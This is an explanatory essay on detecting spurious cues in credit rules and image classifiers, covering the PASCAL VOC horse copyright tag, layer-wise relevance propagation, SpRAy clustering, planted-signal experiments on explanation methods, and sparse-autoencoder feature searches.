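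The reason given in a notice can also mislead applicants. In the broker's version of the example, they could have succeeded by submitting complete papers, but a notice that mentions only residence suggests that they would have to move.

Kesari and Verstraete (2025), in *Stories, Statistics, and the Regulation of Alternative Data*, found that American regulators variously ask for a "concrete", "sufficient", "obvious" or "logical" link between a factor and creditworthiness. In practice, they argue, credit law treats a factor as causal if someone can tell a plausible story about it. Statisticians demand much more, because they want to rule out other explanations.

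A plausible explanation for a correlation proves little, because people can invent one after seeing the correlation. For example, a Canadian credit executive found that people who bought cheap, generic motor oil were more likely to miss credit card payments than people who bought expensive oil. Buyers of expensive oil may be more conscientious, or they may come from wealthy families, who tend to drive cars that need it. Both explanations fit the data.

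The same is true of correlations that arose by chance. If four people from District 417 were unsuccessful, a lender could explain the pattern by a closed factory or falling house prices. A postcode might still attract scrutiny, because Kesari and Verstraete report that society already regards it as an unfair basis for lending, but a rule about debt, savings and years in a job would seem reasonable even if it covered only three people. Kesari and Verstraete propose that regulators treat predictive accuracy as something to be tested rather than inferred from a plausible explanation. Testing a rule that covers so few people means finding new applicants who meet its conditions. Regulation B does not require the lender to do this before citing the factor, or to tell the applicant how many earlier cases the rule came from.

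## Finding a hidden cue in image models

A reviewer who reads a credit model's rules can find one about District 417. An image classifier has no written rules, and its inputs are pixels rather than named features, so Rudin's advice to build a readable model is harder to follow. Developers mostly use post-hoc explanations. These exposed an irrelevant cue in a well-known set of horse photographs, but in a later experiment they rarely helped people who did not already know what to look for.

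### A tag on a fifth of the horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that show twenty kinds of object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used it to compare a neural network pretrained on ImageNet with an older type of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier. The older type describes many small patches of an image numerically, summarises the descriptions and adds up weighted features of the summary.

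The two classifiers seemed about equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how reliably a classifier ranks photographs of horses above all others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. The gap was much larger for sheep, where the network scored 74.0% and the Fisher vector classifier scored 49.6%.

The horse score was misleading because the Fisher vector classifier had learned to rely on a source tag, a line of copyright text. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag at the bottom or in the bottom left corner. It was about as common in the test photographs as in the training photographs, so relying on it raised the test score. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

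Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the case further in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. To confirm that the tag mattered, they edited it out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the classifier now predicted "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

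These edits show that the tag can determine a prediction, but they don't show how many of the classifier's correct answers depended on it. Many of the other horse photographs came from riding competitions, where the classifier could use the hurdles instead.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one classifier learned the rule. The Fisher vector classifier summarises eight areas of the image separately (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), so it can give a large weight to a pattern in one corner. The network had already learned from ImageNet what zebras and sorrel horses look like, so the tag was less useful to it.

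### Tracing a prediction back to pixels

The researchers found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which divides a classifier's score for "horse" among the pixels of the image. In a neural network, each unit combines the outputs of units in the layer before it. LRP starts with the final score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it:

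*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

*R*ⱼ is the share, or relevance, of unit *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, LRP assigns them 4 and 2. The relevance of a unit that contributes to several later units is the sum of the shares it receives from them. In the basic version, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevance adds up to the original score. The result is a heatmap, an image in which colour shows how much each pixel counted for or against the prediction.

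Bach and colleagues adapted LRP to the Fisher vector classifier, adding a constant to prevent division by numbers close to zero. As a result, the relevance values no longer add up exactly to the classifier's score. To check that the heatmaps were still meaningful, they replaced parts of each image with noise, starting with the parts with the highest relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced parts in random order.

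The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest over the tag for horses and over the water for boats, and the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The network's heatmaps followed the outline of the boat.

The tag was also visible when Bach and colleagues averaged the heatmaps for a random sample of horse photographs. Averaging therefore does not always hide a cue that only some images contain. The tag appeared in one image out of five, always near the same edge.

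### Clustering the heatmaps

Looking through thousands of heatmaps takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to group them automatically. SpRAy first shrinks all the heatmaps for one class to the same small size and links each heatmap to those most similar to it. It then looks for groups of heatmaps with many links to each other and few to the rest.

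To find these groups, SpRAy uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *W*. *W* contains a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and *D* lists each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal. *L* has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. For example, if four heatmaps are linked in two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If one extra link connects the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. There is now only one zero, but the jump from 0.59 to 2, called an eigengap, still suggests two groups.

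For the Fisher vector classifier's horse images, SpRAy found four groups:

- A horse, usually with a rider
- A source tag in an upright photograph
- Hurdles and other equipment
- A source tag in a wide photograph

SpRAy groups heatmaps rather than photographs because a model can make the same prediction for the same reason on two very different photographs. A person still has to look at a few examples from each group and decide whether the reason is a good one. Hurdles, for instance, are some evidence that a horse is nearby.

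The researchers had known about the horse tag since 2015, so it was an easy test in one respect. When they applied SpRAy to the neural network, they found a new cue in the aeroplane images. The network needs square images, so they had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output. The team had previously inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand without noticing this cue.

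Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, have since released a set of programs that calculate heatmaps, group them and display the groups alongside the images. They report that researchers used these programs to find systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* also describes Class Artifact Compensation, a way to suppress such a cue in a finished model.

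### An experiment with planted signals

Researchers cannot tell from successes like the horse tag how many cues the same methods miss. To measure this, they need models with known faults. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such models and tested whether someone unaware of the faults could find them using explanations.

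The experiments used 12,282 training X-rays of hands labelled by stage of bone development, 5,778 training X-rays of knees labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each experiment, one class contained a planted signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, the tag could be pasted onto the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty class.

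They then tested each network by adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes. They called the network spurious if it moved more than 85% of these images to the marked class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class. (Yang and colleagues' spurious score also counts smaller changes in probability.) The signals were strong and common, so they should have been easier to find than a mark on three images.

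The team tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** produces heatmaps. The team used four methods, though not LRP. The simplest calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.
- **Concept activation** tests whether a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". It compares the network's internal activity for images with and without the concept, and measures whether moving towards the concept raises the score for the class. The method used here is called TCAV.
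- **Training point ranking** estimates which training images had the most influence on a prediction.

For heatmaps, the researchers measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons, shown here for the hand X-rays with the range across the four methods:

| Heatmaps compared | Desired result | Tag | Blur |
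|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on marked images, and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on unmarked images | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on marked images | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The top row represents someone who already suspects the signal. The heatmaps located the tag reasonably well but missed the blur. (A table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison with blur, so the low figures need some caution.)

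The middle row shows results for someone who has only ordinary images. High similarity means that a faulty network's heatmaps look like a sound network's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not reveal an unknown signal. For the tag, however, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The heatmaps therefore differed, but the difference did not necessarily point to a tag. Heatmaps from two sound networks with different random seeds might differ just as much, and comparing them would have made the figures easier to interpret.

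The false alarms in the bottom row show that the heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. In a separate comparison, the normal network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal heatmap for a faulty network. A bright spot over a tag therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the tag. The horse case is more convincing because the researchers also edited the photographs.

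When the researchers tested for each cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the TCAV results for the faulty networks looked like those for the sound ones. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

Training point ranking worked only if the user chose a test image with the planted signal and noticed that the most influential training images had it too. A common quality check measures the share of the most influential images that belong to the same class as the test image. This share rose when the network relied on the signal, so the check made the faulty networks look better.

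Some methods look for concepts automatically, for example by dividing images into segments and grouping similar ones. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, this approach separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The team also asked 200 people to assess networks that classified dog breeds. About half of these people had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw one kind of explanation, while a control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals.

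| Median rating | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Of the explanations tested, only TCAV tended to lead people to reject the spurious network, and only when they had also been given a warning.

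Heatmaps and TCAV still helped somewhat. People who saw them without a warning gave the spurious network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and still gave the normal network a 4. Training point ranking lowered the ratings of both networks, so it made people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart. A rating of 3 might lead a careful developer to investigate further, but it might not stop a company from using the network.

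### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations contain more information about spurious signals than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. They also criticise those measures because random noise in place of a heatmap still scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, compared with 1 for a perfect heatmap. Similarity scores for different kinds of explanation also use different scales, so researchers cannot compare them directly.

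The proposed Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human reader with a second classifier, which sees an explanation and guesses whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. The score is this classifier's accuracy. A score of 50% is no better than guessing and suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the signal.

The team used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each type, and the team tested it on the other 30 of each. The table shows the range of its accuracy across the three signals:

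| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (scenes with depth) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 71.7–83.1% | 98.7–100% |
| Influential training images | 79.5–88.7% | 67.5–86.7% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 70.7–74.4% | 56.9–72.0% |

All the results were above 50%, so every method carried some information. In the 3dshapes experiments, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when it saw only heatmaps for unmarked images from other classes. According to Cardozo and colleagues, these heatmaps contained no obvious sign that a person could use.

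The study shows that the heatmaps contain the information, but a person looking at them would probably not benefit from it. This is consistent with the poor results with human participants. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults the researchers knew, whereas a developer usually has one network and does not know whether it has a fault. The two types of network were also trained on different data, so the classifier may have recognised other side effects of that difference.

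A useful tool would have to detect signals that were absent from its own training. Researchers could test this by training the second classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then checking whether it identifies networks that rely on noise.

### Searching inside newer networks

Recent methods try to find suspicious features without asking the user to name them. Many are for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches called tokens. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, 2025) removes one token at a time and measures the effect on the prediction. This is like changing only the district in a loan application, except that the method tries every part of the image.

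Kang tested the method on ImageNet and in a case study of invasive breast masses. It identified spurious correlations, and the training method substantially affected how much networks with the same architecture relied on them. A 224-by-224-pixel image divided into 16-pixel squares has 196 tokens, so checking it takes 197 predictions, one for the complete image and one with each token removed. The method suits local cues such as tags but would probably be less effective for a blurred background, because removing one token leaves the blur everywhere else.

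Another approach uses sparse autoencoders to examine a network's internal activity. A network represents each image patch as a list of numbers, and a single number can help represent many different things. As *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, a sparse autoencoder converts this list into another in which most entries are zero, then approximately reconstructs the original from it. Ideally, each entry, or unit, in the new list responds to one recognisable thing, such as fur or printed text.

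*BlueGlass* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity in one layer of Grounding DINO, a network that locates objects in images. For each unit in the autoencoder, the researchers collected the 64 photo regions that activated it most strongly, and a person looked for what those regions had in common. This revealed a unit that responded strongly to hands, without anyone having to suspect hands in advance. The researchers interpret it as a probable spurious correlation. However, a unit that responds to hands could also be useful for detecting people, so testing this interpretation would require changing the unit's activity and seeing which predictions change.

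*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) made this kind of change, but started with a known cue. The researchers divided the training images into those with the cue and those without it. They set to zero the units whose average activity was higher in images with the cue by more than a threshold, then measured the effect on accuracy. They tried thresholds from 0.000001 to 1 in each layer, looking for settings that raised accuracy for the worst-performing group without lowering it too much for the others. The method can help repair a network, but only after someone has found the cue and labeled the images that contain it.

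*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to automate the discovery as well. It maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and the strength of the connections between them, then searches for concepts that the network relies on to recognise a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. The paper illustrates this with cues for two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds.

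These examples show that the search can work, but two classes are too few to estimate how often it does. A stronger test would plant many different signals, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and count how many the method finds without help. The definition could also cover useful features of small subgroups. In the earlier blackbird example, the method could flag the white feathers as well as the scratched lens, because both rarely appear with blackbirds in unbiased data.

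### Looking for a cue in three images

The horse tag was common enough to find by looking at a modest number of heatmaps. If a fifth of the images contain a cue, a random sample of twenty has about a 99% chance of including at least one. But if only three of 6,000 images of the digit zero have a mark, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, a developer would have to look at about 3,800 heatmaps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one marked image.

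The search should include the training images, because a held-out set may contain no marked zeros, just as it may contain no one from District 417. A company that buys a network without its training data may have no image that reveals the problem.

Even with the right images, averages would hide the mark. In an average heatmap for all 6,000 zeros, a mark on three images would be 400 times fainter than an equally strong mark on a fifth of them. The same happens inside the network, where a unit with an activity of 5 for the three marked images and zero for the rest has an average of 0.0025. Sorting images by the unit's activity, as *BlueGlass* does, would put the marked images first. But someone looking for something common to all 64 top examples could still miss a mark that appears in only three.

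Clustering can also miss a group that is too small. Lapuschkin and colleagues linked each heatmap to its log(*n*) nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of heatmaps. For 6,000 heatmaps, that is about nine. Each of the three marked zeros can have only the other two as marked neighbours, so at least seven of its links would lead to ordinary zeros. The three could not form a separate group, however similar their heatmaps were. Using fewer neighbours would help, but might also divide the ordinary zeros into many meaningless groups.

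A simpler option is to rank individual images by how unusual their heatmaps are. Bach and colleagues developed a measure for datasets that include a box around each object. It divides the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. They used it to compare whole classes, but a developer could also sort single images by it. Three marked images with a high ratio would come first, even if they barely changed the class average. The measure would miss a mark inside the box, and it would count the sky in a box around a slanting aeroplane as part of the object.

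Once the developer has found a suspicious mark, it is easy to test directly. Erasing the mark from the three images shows whether those predictions depend on it. Pasting it onto a few hundred images of other digits shows whether the network has learned a rule it would apply to new cases.
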